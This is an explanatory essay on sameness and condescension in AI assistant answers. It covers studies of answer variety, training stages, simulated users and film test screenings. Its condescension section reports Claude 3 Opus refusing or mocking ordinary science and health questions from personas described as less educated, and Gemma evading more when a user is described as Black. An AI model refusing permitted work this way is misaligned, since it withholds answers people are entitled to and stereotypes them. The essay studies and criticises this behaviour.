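In all of the 13 languages except Basque, two models' answers resembled each other more than two people's did. Switching to a different model closed about half the gap in variety between one model's answers and those of different people. The house-hunters' letters would vary more if they used different assistants, but probably not as much as if they wrote their own.

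The comparison with humans has weaknesses. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and different people's, but the researchers did not run that check for the comparison between models. Three volunteers per request is also a small sample.

More variety is not always better. The smallest Gemma model's answers looked very varied in Japanese and Basque because its writing became incoherent in those languages. More generally, the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were relative to people's. Some of the variety in weaker models' answers may therefore be mistakes.

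### Whether a different prompt is enough

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve variety during training, because answers stayed similar even with the sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the method does this. They tested prompts instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

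All five alternative prompts increased the variety of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, the answers from all models together varied in almost three times as many effective directions as before. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Among answers that the labeling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest prompts. The share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled.

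Prompts can therefore make a model repeat its most common idea less often. Verbalized Sampling also does this, by asking for several answers at once. It is less certain whether a more colorful prompt gives people more ideas or just stranger wording for the ones they would have received anyway. A company could add such instructions itself so that users wouldn't need to know about them, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the resulting metaphors were any good.

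### Similar content in different forms

Embeddings also miss much of what people notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with people's judgments of shared meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The embedding scores were almost unrelated to whether people thought two answers were similar in form. One pair had an embedding score of 0.85, which would count as highly similar in the hivemind study, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

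The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using 279 requests. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

where each term is an average distance. "Within" is the distance between one model's answers to the same request, "between" is the distance between different models' answers to it, and "random" is the distance between answers drawn from all the requests and models. An N of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an N of 0 means that they differ as much as a random pair.

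| Feature of the answers | Within one model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of closing line | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

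The models' answers mostly covered similar points but differed in wording, length and layout. Each model also opened and closed its answers in a recognizable way. These differences may matter to a reader who wants a short answer without headings, but they would not help someone looking for a second opinion, who needs different content.

Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models to see whether models are becoming more alike. Variation within a model decreased on 17 of the 22 measures where it changed significantly, so the models had become more repetitive. But the distance between models increased on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly, and their closing lines diverged most.

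The models moved 10 percent closer together in meaning when measured by embeddings, but 9.6 percent further apart when measured by sentence-level matching. Sentence-level matching tracked human judgments better, so the claim that models are converging on the same content looks doubtful. The comparison covers only small open models, whose sizes and designs changed from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the assistants most people use.

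### People writing with AI

Many people use assistants to edit their work as well as to find information, so similar answers could have more than a limited effect on human writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this editing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, using more than 880,000 texts.

Researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and tracked the variance in scores each month. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the abstracts, it was already declining before the release but fell faster afterward. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in local news. These data can't rule out other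 causes, such as a change in who was posting.

In a more direct test of the effect, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as requests to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The statistically significant reductions in variance that they reported ranged from 21 to 50 percent. Variance is based on squared differences from the mean, so the typical spread of scores shrank by 11 to 29 percent.

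The effect depended on the model and the request. With a grammar prompt, Llama 3 increased the variation in the abstracts' complexity by about 23 percent. The experiment also used three models that are now old and kept whatever they wrote, whereas real users can reject an edit or ask for their own style.

Rewriting also hid information about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then tested the programs on the rewritten versions. The score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. Scores for the other traits, such as personality and political affiliation, also fell but stayed above chance.

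The programs erred in consistent directions, classifying authors as older, male and Democratic more often after the texts were rewritten than before. The rewritten texts therefore seem to converge on a particular kind of writer, closer to a stereotype than to the group's average. But the programs were trained only on unedited writing, and they may simply have associated correct, formal prose with older people.

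Using an assistant can still be a good choice for each writer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes earlier experiments in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. In another experiment, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people using a different creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from person to person. Likewise, each house-hunter may send a better letter than they could have written alone, but the seller may find it harder to tell the twenty buyers apart.

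### Chatbots compared with web search

Agreement between answers to factual questions is often desirable, and the concern is what they all leave out. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 systems on 155 topics, many of them about important people and events in 12 countries. Each system answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic. The researchers split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied each other.

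They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims with the same formula as for the time metaphors. A more varied source keeps producing new claims for longer, so they trimmed the samples until each was about equally complete.

AI answers have generally become more varied over the past three years. Variety rose in successive versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's models, though not consistently in Qwen. Yet every system's answers were less varied than the first 40 pages of Google results on the same topic. GPT-5 came closest but was still at least 18.7 percent less varied, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

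The study measures the range of claims a source can supply, but few people read 40 pages of search results or ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. One person's experience might be the reverse of the study's finding, since someone who opens only the first search result could easily encounter fewer claims than someone who reads a long chatbot answer. The difference in range matters more for a whole population, because people who open different pages learn different things, while people who ask the same chatbot will mostly get the same claims.

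The formula also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. This may partly explain why smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones, since smaller models tend to make more mistakes. Giving a model search results increased variety, but more for topics about the United States than for topics about some other countries. For country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one, so the answers fit English readers best.

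The increase that Wright and colleagues found seems to conflict with the growing repetition that Qiu and colleagues found. But Wright's team varied the wording of each request, while Qiu's team repeated the same wording. Both findings could be right if newer models produce a wider range of information about a topic and respond more to differences between requests, but answer any particular request more predictably.

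### Which stage of training is responsible

Optimizing for an average user is a plausible explanation for the sameness of AI answers only if preference training causes it. Studies of open models have shown large losses of variety both when models learn to imitate example answers and during preference training, and the share lost at each stage depends on the data.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues also examined versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference training, and were rewarded for things like correct mathematics or code. These versions kept 93 percent of the pretrained model's variety of meaning. In creative writing they lost almost none, but a judging model chose their stories over the pretrained model's only about half the time, so their stories had hardly improved.

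Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the reduction remained in a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent in a test of basic programming. Some of the steepest losses were on contested questions about values. The version of Olmo 3 that was trained to imitate two other models lost 78 percent of its variety on prompts from PRISM, the international survey of what people want from AI.

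The strongest claim against preference training is secondhand. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which direct preference optimization reduced variety but imitation did not. For 40 to 79 percent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers given after training had the same meaning. However, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned the right answer should repeat it.

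Preference training may also make different models' answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each training stage. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after a final round of reinforcement learning, while their use of headers and their opening and closing lines became less alike. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the distance may have fallen because of similar training data rather than because human raters everywhere like the same things.

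A reward model would make AI answers even more alike if it gave equally good answers different scores. To test whether this happens, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs, then compared the averages with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. The scores correlated less with people's ratings when the answers were similar in quality and when raters disagreed. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because correlations tend to be weaker when answers differ less in quality. But accuracy matters most for these answers, because preference training can turn even an arbitrary difference in score into a strong tendency.

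*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace a habit in AI writing to its source. Hamilton and Mimno gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88 percent of them. Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character named Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English novels.

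Hamilton and Mimno then searched the published training data of Olmo 3. The words were rare in the pretraining text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in later training, about 4 percent, contained any of them.

| Training stage of Olmo 3 | Stories | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (chosen answers) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
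| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The rising share suggests the later stages strengthened the habit, but most of the lighthouse stories were in the imitation data. The direct test would be to retrain a model without those stories, but Hamilton and Mimno only counted words. They think all current models probably trained on preference data containing these words, but the companies have not published their preference data.

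Typicality bias doesn't explain Elias well, because it makes common choices more common and Elias was rare at every stage. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill much of the story collection, leaving harmless tales of lighthouse keepers. If so, a concern for safety would have produced the sameness without anyone averaging readers' tastes.

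Learning from examples doesn't always cause collapse, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability that two independent answers are the same, which it calls a collision. If people answer a survey question yes or no in equal numbers, two people's answers match half the time. If a model says yes 90 percent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Dividing 0.82 by 0.5 gives a collision ratio of 1.64. A ratio of 1 would match people exactly, and a lower ratio would mean too much variety.

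When preference training turns a 60/40 split into 98/2, the probability of a collision rises from 0.52 to 0.96.

On three large surveys of public opinion, three of the four models in the study had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 on programming problems, where the baseline was solutions written by people and the measure was similarity rather than exact matches. Some models were more repetitive than people and others less so. Training on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

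The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore reproduce roughly the right amount of variety. The researchers trained four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) to reproduce the whole range of human answers, whereas preference training rewards an assistant for whichever answer scores highest.

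## Condescension and the stereotyped user

Condescension is harder to measure than blandness or sameness because it depends on who is asking. A definition of "interest" may insult a mortgage broker but help a first-time buyer, so researchers have to know something about the user as well as the answer.

An assistant can talk down to people in two ways. In *blanket condescension*, it treats everyone as the same imagined novice or vulnerable person. In *targeted condescension*, it guesses a user's group from cues such as dialect or a stated background and responds as if the user fit a stereotype of that group.

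### One medical question

Suppose someone asks when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. A short, useful answer is around day 14 of a 28-day cycle, though the day varies a good deal.

When a user asks which day ovulation happens, an assistant prone to blanket condescension explains what ovulation is, warns against relying on dates for contraception, and recommends a doctor before giving the day. It gives the same reply to a teenager revising for an exam, a couple hoping to conceive, and a midwife. The reply may suit the teenager, but the midwife has to read three things she already knows to get to the answer.

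*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports a case of targeted condescension. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, correctly answered a question about ovulation when it had no information about the user. When told the user was a Russian villager with little schooling, it answered the same question by saying that ovulation was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and folk music. It called the question a matter for a doctor and offered to change the subject.

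An assistant that gave everyone the same answer would have told the villager the day. The assistant tailored its answer to him crudely, and the remedy is to rely less on weak clues about him. The midwife has the opposite problem, because she would get a better answer if the assistant took her profession into account. If a developer responds to her complaint by telling the assistant to adapt to whatever it can infer about people, the villager may get even worse answers.

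Tailoring by group can fail individuals even when the stereotype is accurate. Suppose graduates average 60 points on a biology test and people who left school early average 40, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group, and the groups are equally large. If the assistant pitches every answer at 50, the average squared difference between the answer's level and the user's score is 500. Pitching answers at 40 for early leavers and 60 for graduates reduces it to 400. But about 40 percent of early leavers score above 45, so an answer pitched at 50 suits them better than one pitched at 40. If the assistant exaggerates the difference between the groups and pitches answers at 30 and 70, the average squared difference is 500 again, the same as without tailoring.

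### Users with little schooling

Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave three models two sets of multiple-choice questions, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They asked the questions on their own and also after a short biography, such as that of a Harvard-educated neuroscientist, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", or Alexei, the Russian villager. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model failed to choose an answer, which the researchers counted as refusals.

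| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.90 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users about three times as often as anyone else, although neither being foreign nor having less education made much difference alone. The topics it refused to discuss with some of these users included nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks.

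In another test, the researchers matched biographies in everything except education and country. Claude answered 94.8 percent of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3 percent for a less educated one. For the Americans, the figures were 94.1 and 91.7 percent. Refusals count against these scores, so they account for some of the drop. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. Llama 3 did worse on the science questions with every biography, falling from 88.7 percent without one to 67.4 for the educated American and 66.0 for the less educated Iranian. Its drop seems to come from having any biography in the prompt.

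The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The rate was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other two models. One reply about investing began with a stage direction about speaking "simple, broken English". Another called the terms in a question "mighty big scientific words".

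In many of these replies, Claude speaks as if it were the user. The investing reply continues, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt contained only a biography, a multiple-choice question and an instruction to pick an answer, so Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play. That would insult a real Alexei, but it differs from judging that he couldn't understand the answer. Other replies did make that judgment. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed outside his experience and that it did not want to mislead him by guessing.

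Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF might be responsible in two ways. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and training may teach models to withhold an answer from someone it could misinform. They did not test either explanation. Both would require training to link the user's background to the rating, but raters often know only the user's request.

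The biographies are a weakness of the study. People rarely describe their background before asking a question about the water cycle, and a language model wrote most of the biographies in the main experiment. The researchers acknowledge that such models tend to caricature people, which may have exaggerated the results. They consider the experiment relevant because assistants that remember earlier conversations can build similar descriptions of their users.

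### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

Newer tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and on how it learns about the user. A follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), compared stating an identity with writing in a dialect. Two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a line identifying the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others omitted that line and gave the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the local English of Singapore.

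Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 of about 13,200 cases. It refused on policy grounds in only 38 of these and evaded in the rest, for example by asking for the full prompt. The evasions were distributed very unevenly.

| How Gemma learned about the user | Evasions | Approximate share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" stated | 630 | 29% |
| "White" or "Singaporean" stated (two conditions together) | 848 | 19% |
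| Instruction in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in standard English, nothing stated | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works like a "jailbreak" that bypasses the model's safety training, but the standard English row makes this doubtful. Without a biography, Gemma rarely evaded requests in standard English either, so most of the difference is probably due to the biography rather than the dialect, though Singlish did reduce evasions further. Some evasions may also have been due to confusion, since an unfinished sentence can look like an incomplete request. But confusion wouldn't explain why Gemma evaded more often when the biography contained the word "Black" instead of "White".

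The user's identity also affected the content of the answers. Gemma and Qwen gave vague answers about the legal troubles of the politician Jesse Jackson Jr. when the user was described as Black or Singaporean, and blunter ones when the instruction was in dialect. One reply about anarchism in Algeria ended by wishing the Black sales executive luck with his sales work.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) measured which adjectives models associated with dialect speakers and what decisions the models made about them. Every model they tested was biased against dialect speakers, and here too the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it contained a sentence in it. The study did not measure how models talk to dialect speakers, but these associations could supply the stereotype for a condescending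 answer.

Refusals are easy to count, but counting them misses answers that patronize the user. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model answered all 30 prompts for each of eight identity groups, so a test for refusals alone would have found no difference between the groups. Answer length was also similar, at 145 to 155 words, but tone and framing differed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a language model to label the tone of each answer, and one label covers answers that help but assume low competence. The labeling model is told to judge the answer against the question, so it would have trouble with the ovulation example, where the same explanation suits the teenager and patronizes the midwife.

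### What dialect speakers thought of the replies

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected informal writing in ten varieties of English, such as letters, text messages and Reddit posts, had GPT-3.5 reply to it, and asked people about the replies. The standard varieties were American and British English. The others were African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

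By default, GPT-3.5 mostly ignored the writer's variety of English and replied as if to one standard reader. Its replies kept 78 percent of the distinctive features of American English and 72 percent for British English, but only 16 percent for Indian English and 2 percent for Jamaican English. It also switched toward American spelling, even when replying to British writers.

Native speakers of each variety then rated 879 replies on five-point scales. Speakers of the eight other varieties rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies on average 15 percent worse for condescension than American and British speakers did. Their ratings were also 25 percent worse for demeaning content, 19 percent worse for stereotyping and 9 percent worse for understanding the message. Replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English seemed especially condescending. However, speakers of the non-standard varieties rated the replies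 about 10 percent more respectful, perhaps because they associate standard English with respect.

Telling the models to match the writer's style did not solve the problem. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's ratings for stereotyping rose by 9 percent and for comprehension fell by 6 percent, with no significant change in condescension. GPT-4, given the same instruction, understood the messages better and seemed warmer than GPT-3.5, but its stereotyping ratings were 18 percent higher. One Singaporean participant found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply cringeworthy, but a Nigerian participant was glad that ChatGPT responded almost like people they knew.

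These ratings are the most direct evidence of condescension, but they have limits. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so stricter raters could explain some of the gap. The American and British messages came from Reddit, while many others were personal letters, and letters may call for a different kind of reply. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so its ordinary replies might have been better or worse.

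More recent studies of less fluent English measure the quality of answers rather than condescension. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Weaker organization and vocabulary in a request led to weaker organization and vocabulary in the answer, though the models did not copy spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, while using a model ten times as large raised it by about 0.21 points.

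Matching someone's style can be considerate in a conversation, but it doesn't help a person who wants a better-written email than they could write themselves. Some of the loss in quality is hard to call unfair, though, because one aspect of fluency was how fully the request developed its ideas, and anyone who makes a vague request is likely to get a worse answer.

The differences may be small in practice. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models that take spoken requests and found that six gave significantly less safe or fair responses to non-native English speakers, though the effect was negligible for most of the models.

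Preference training could contribute to these gaps. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4 percentage points less accurate on African American English and often scored text in mainstream English higher. They also cite estimates that African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major training collections. A model trained on so little of a dialect may misunderstand it regardless of what its raters prefer.

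### How OpenAI describes the user

Developers also put in writing how much an assistant should assume about people. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The April 2025 version distinguishes defaults that a user must explicitly override from *guidelines*, which context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wrote that it made as many instructions as possible into guidelines to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic".

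Letting context override a guideline works well against blanket condescension. A midwife who mentions her job shouldn't also have to ask the assistant to leave out the basics. But that context includes background knowledge and the user's history, which are also the sources of stereotypes. The policy depends on the model treating "I'm a midwife" as good evidence of what someone knows, and "I live in a village" as almost none.

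OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address, and groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants.

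Respecting people's agency and caring for them can lead to different answers. On the ovulation question, agency is a reason to give the day and the usual variation so that people can decide for themselves, while care is a reason to warn anyone who might rely on the answer to avoid pregnancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases.

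OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, explains that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The document therefore relies less on a single imagined reader and more on the model's guesses about actual readers. KIberblick also notes OpenAI's caveat that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

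OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than act on their own view of what is good for society. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so a business can still have its assistant address every customer as a beginner.

### Choosing one reply for a varied crowd

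Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company thinks the model should act and why. When Claude doesn't know who it is talking to, the constitution instead has it imagine the range of people who might send a given message.

Choosing a reply for a crowd means working out how each possible reply would affect each person, and then adding up the results. Designing for the average person instead means combining everyone into one person and working out what that person needs.

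Suppose 1,000 people ask the ovulation question, and 50 of them plan to use the answer to avoid pregnancy. The average asker's interest in contraception is too slight to lead to any risk, so neither the average asker nor the most common one needs a warning. But if the answer is worth 20 units to each person, reading a one-sentence warning reduces that value by one unit, and the warning saves each of the 50 people an average loss of 100 units, then including it produces a net gain of 4,000 units.

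| Reply | Value of the answer | Cost of reading the warning | Loss to the 50 at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day alone | 20,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| The day with a short warning | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 19,000 |
| Referral to a doctor, no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short warning is best for the group as a whole, even though 950 people would have been slightly better off without it. Caution is justified here because a few askers are at risk, just as Daniels's doorway has to suit tall men even though most people are shorter. Refusing does much worse in the same calculation, because everyone loses the answer and the people at risk gain nothing that a warning wouldn't have given them.

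Refusing can still be right when the stakes are much higher. When one asker in 1,000 is at risk, refusing is better than answering with a warning only if it spares that person a loss of more than 19,000 units. Information that could help someone kill might meet that condition. Only the harm that a refusal prevents counts, and that may be small if the answer is the first result in a web search.

The calculation leaves out the effect of repeated warnings. A midwife who asks 40 questions a day reads 40 warnings and may stop noticing the one that matters. Some people would also object to weighing her irritation against a stranger's safety at all, because they think adults are entitled to a straight answer. Imagining a crowd prevents stereotyping only if the imagined crowd is realistic. A model told about Alexei might imagine a crowd of simple villagers and again decide to talk about fishing.

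### Simulated users

Many researchers and developers use language models as substitutes for people, so whether a model can simulate a varied group of people also matters in practice. In *silicon sampling*, a researcher gives a model a series of personas, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, asks each persona a survey question, and adds up the answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson objected in 2025 that models make the groups they imitate look more uniform than those groups are.

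Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced part of this problem to how tuned models answer. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

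The researchers measured errors by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. If the target is to answer A 70 percent of the time, a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.3. Across five simple tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for the pretrained versions of three small open models, and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their tuned versions. In successive versions of OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Preference training accounted for less than half of the increase, as with the loss of variety in stories and poems. Mistral's model also got worse with tuning, although its developer describes no RLHF stage.

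Jang and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew surveys as 100 different personas. In a smaller test, they asked each persona the same question 50 times, and 57 percent of the persona and question combinations produced the same answer every time. Each persona consisted of only six traits, such as age, race and party, and so stood for many people who disagree with one another. In those cases, the model gave the whole group a single opinion, which would be reasonable only if the persona were one individual.

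The simulated survey results were 0.46 away from the real ones. Drawing the personas from people who had answered each question did not eliminate the error. Asking the model once to estimate how Americans would answer, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Randomly changing the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the original error by 21 percent. A model may therefore be better at estimating the range of people who might send a message than at simulating them one at a time, although its estimate was still wrong for about a fifth of the answers.

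The preferences attributed to a group of users also depend on the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely travelers of various ages and education levels were to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. It also tested restaurant and product choices. Each model's favorites soon stabilized over repeated answers, but they differed from one model to another. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five destinations less than 13 percent of the time, and changing the model usually altered the results more than rewording the prompt did. These disagreements mean the models can't all be right, but the study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show which model was closest.

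If such simulated users replaced raters in training, they could remove most of a minority's votes from the data before the reward model was trained. Suppose 70 percent of real users prefer a direct answer and 30 percent prefer one with caveats. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the direct answer's reward should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If simulated users choose the direct answer 98 percent of the time, the gap grows to 3.9 points. If the starting model gives each answer equally often and the drift penalty is 1, the trained assistant would then give the direct answer 98 percent of the time instead of 70. A better rule for combining votes would not help, because most of the votes for the other answer would be missing.

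Using simulated users to test whether an assistant is condescending is also risky. A model playing Alexei might accept a reply about fishing because it relies on the same stereotype as the assistant. This problem affects some of the research, since language models wrote most of the biographies in the main experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues and all of the less fluent requests in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues instead used human-written messages and had native speakers judge the replies. Their participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should imitate their dialect, and a persona that gives the same opinion every time would have hidden that disagreement.

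## What test screenings and audience research show

Film studios, television networks and advertisers fitted their products to the pooled reactions of ordinary people long before AI developers did. If this makes products bland, films, series and advertisements should show signs of it too. Much of the evidence is anecdotes from people with a stake in the answer, but there are some numbers from advertising and food testing.

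### How a test screening works

A test screening is a private showing of an unfinished film to members of its expected audience. Kevin Goetz, whose company runs screenings for most widely released American films, described the procedure to Maytum in *Taste Test* (2022). The studio and the researchers first agree on a mix of viewers, such as 60 percent women and 40 percent men. Recruiters screen out "rejectors", people who dislike that kind of film, for example by inviting only those who enjoyed at least three films on a list of 12. Many people who accept don't come, so filling 300 seats can take 1,400 acceptances.

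After the film, the 300 to 400 viewers fill in a questionnaire about their favorite scenes, anything that confused them, the ending, and whether they would recommend the film. About 20 stay for a focus group. The filmmakers get a written report, re-edit or reshoot, and may test the film again.

The main score is usually the percentage of viewers who say they would definitely or probably recommend the film. With 300 viewers at each of two screenings, chance alone can move a score of around 75 percent by about seven points, so a small gain after a re-edit is weak evidence that the film improved.

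Studios also look at the share of viewers who answer "definitely". In the podcast interview *Audience•ology*, Goetz told Ferrari that this figure is related to how much a film earns after its opening weekend. A film that 40 percent of viewers adore and the rest dislike would score higher on "definitely" than a film everyone finds pleasant, but lower on "definitely or probably". Whether testing favors the inoffensive film therefore depends partly on which answers the studio counts.

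### Finding a fault and choosing by score

A test screening can show that viewers are confused, which the filmmakers probably didn't intend. It can also show that viewers prefer one ending to another, and the studio can then choose the ending with the higher score.

According to Den of Geek's *51 Movies And How They Were Affected by Test Screenings*, viewers of Wes Anderson's first film, *Bottle Rocket*, couldn't work out what was happening to the two main characters, so Anderson shot new material. At the first of two test screenings of *Goodfellas*, 40 people walked out within ten minutes, and those who stayed were uncomfortable with the long sequence of the gangster's last day. Martin Scorsese and his editor kept the sequence but sped it up with jump cuts, which also conveyed the effect of the drugs the character was taking.

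*La La Land* shows that fixing a fault can make a film bolder. The filmmakers cut its opening dance number, set on a Los Angeles freeway, from an early version. According to *How test audiences shaped the movies we love* (Chiotakis, 2021), test audiences brought it back. The filmmakers' accounts are less clear about who deserves the credit. The director, Damien Chazelle, said in *'La La Land' director Damien Chazelle reveals surprises* (Murphy, 2017) that the number was missing for about four months, and that he had learned most from watching friends watch the film. The editor, Tom Cross, told Below the Line, a film trade publication, that without the number the first song came almost 20 minutes in, which was too late. Shine, a Chinese news site, quotes the composer, Justin Hurwitz, as saying that after test screenings the filmmakers dropped an orchestral overture so that the film could open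 on the freeway.

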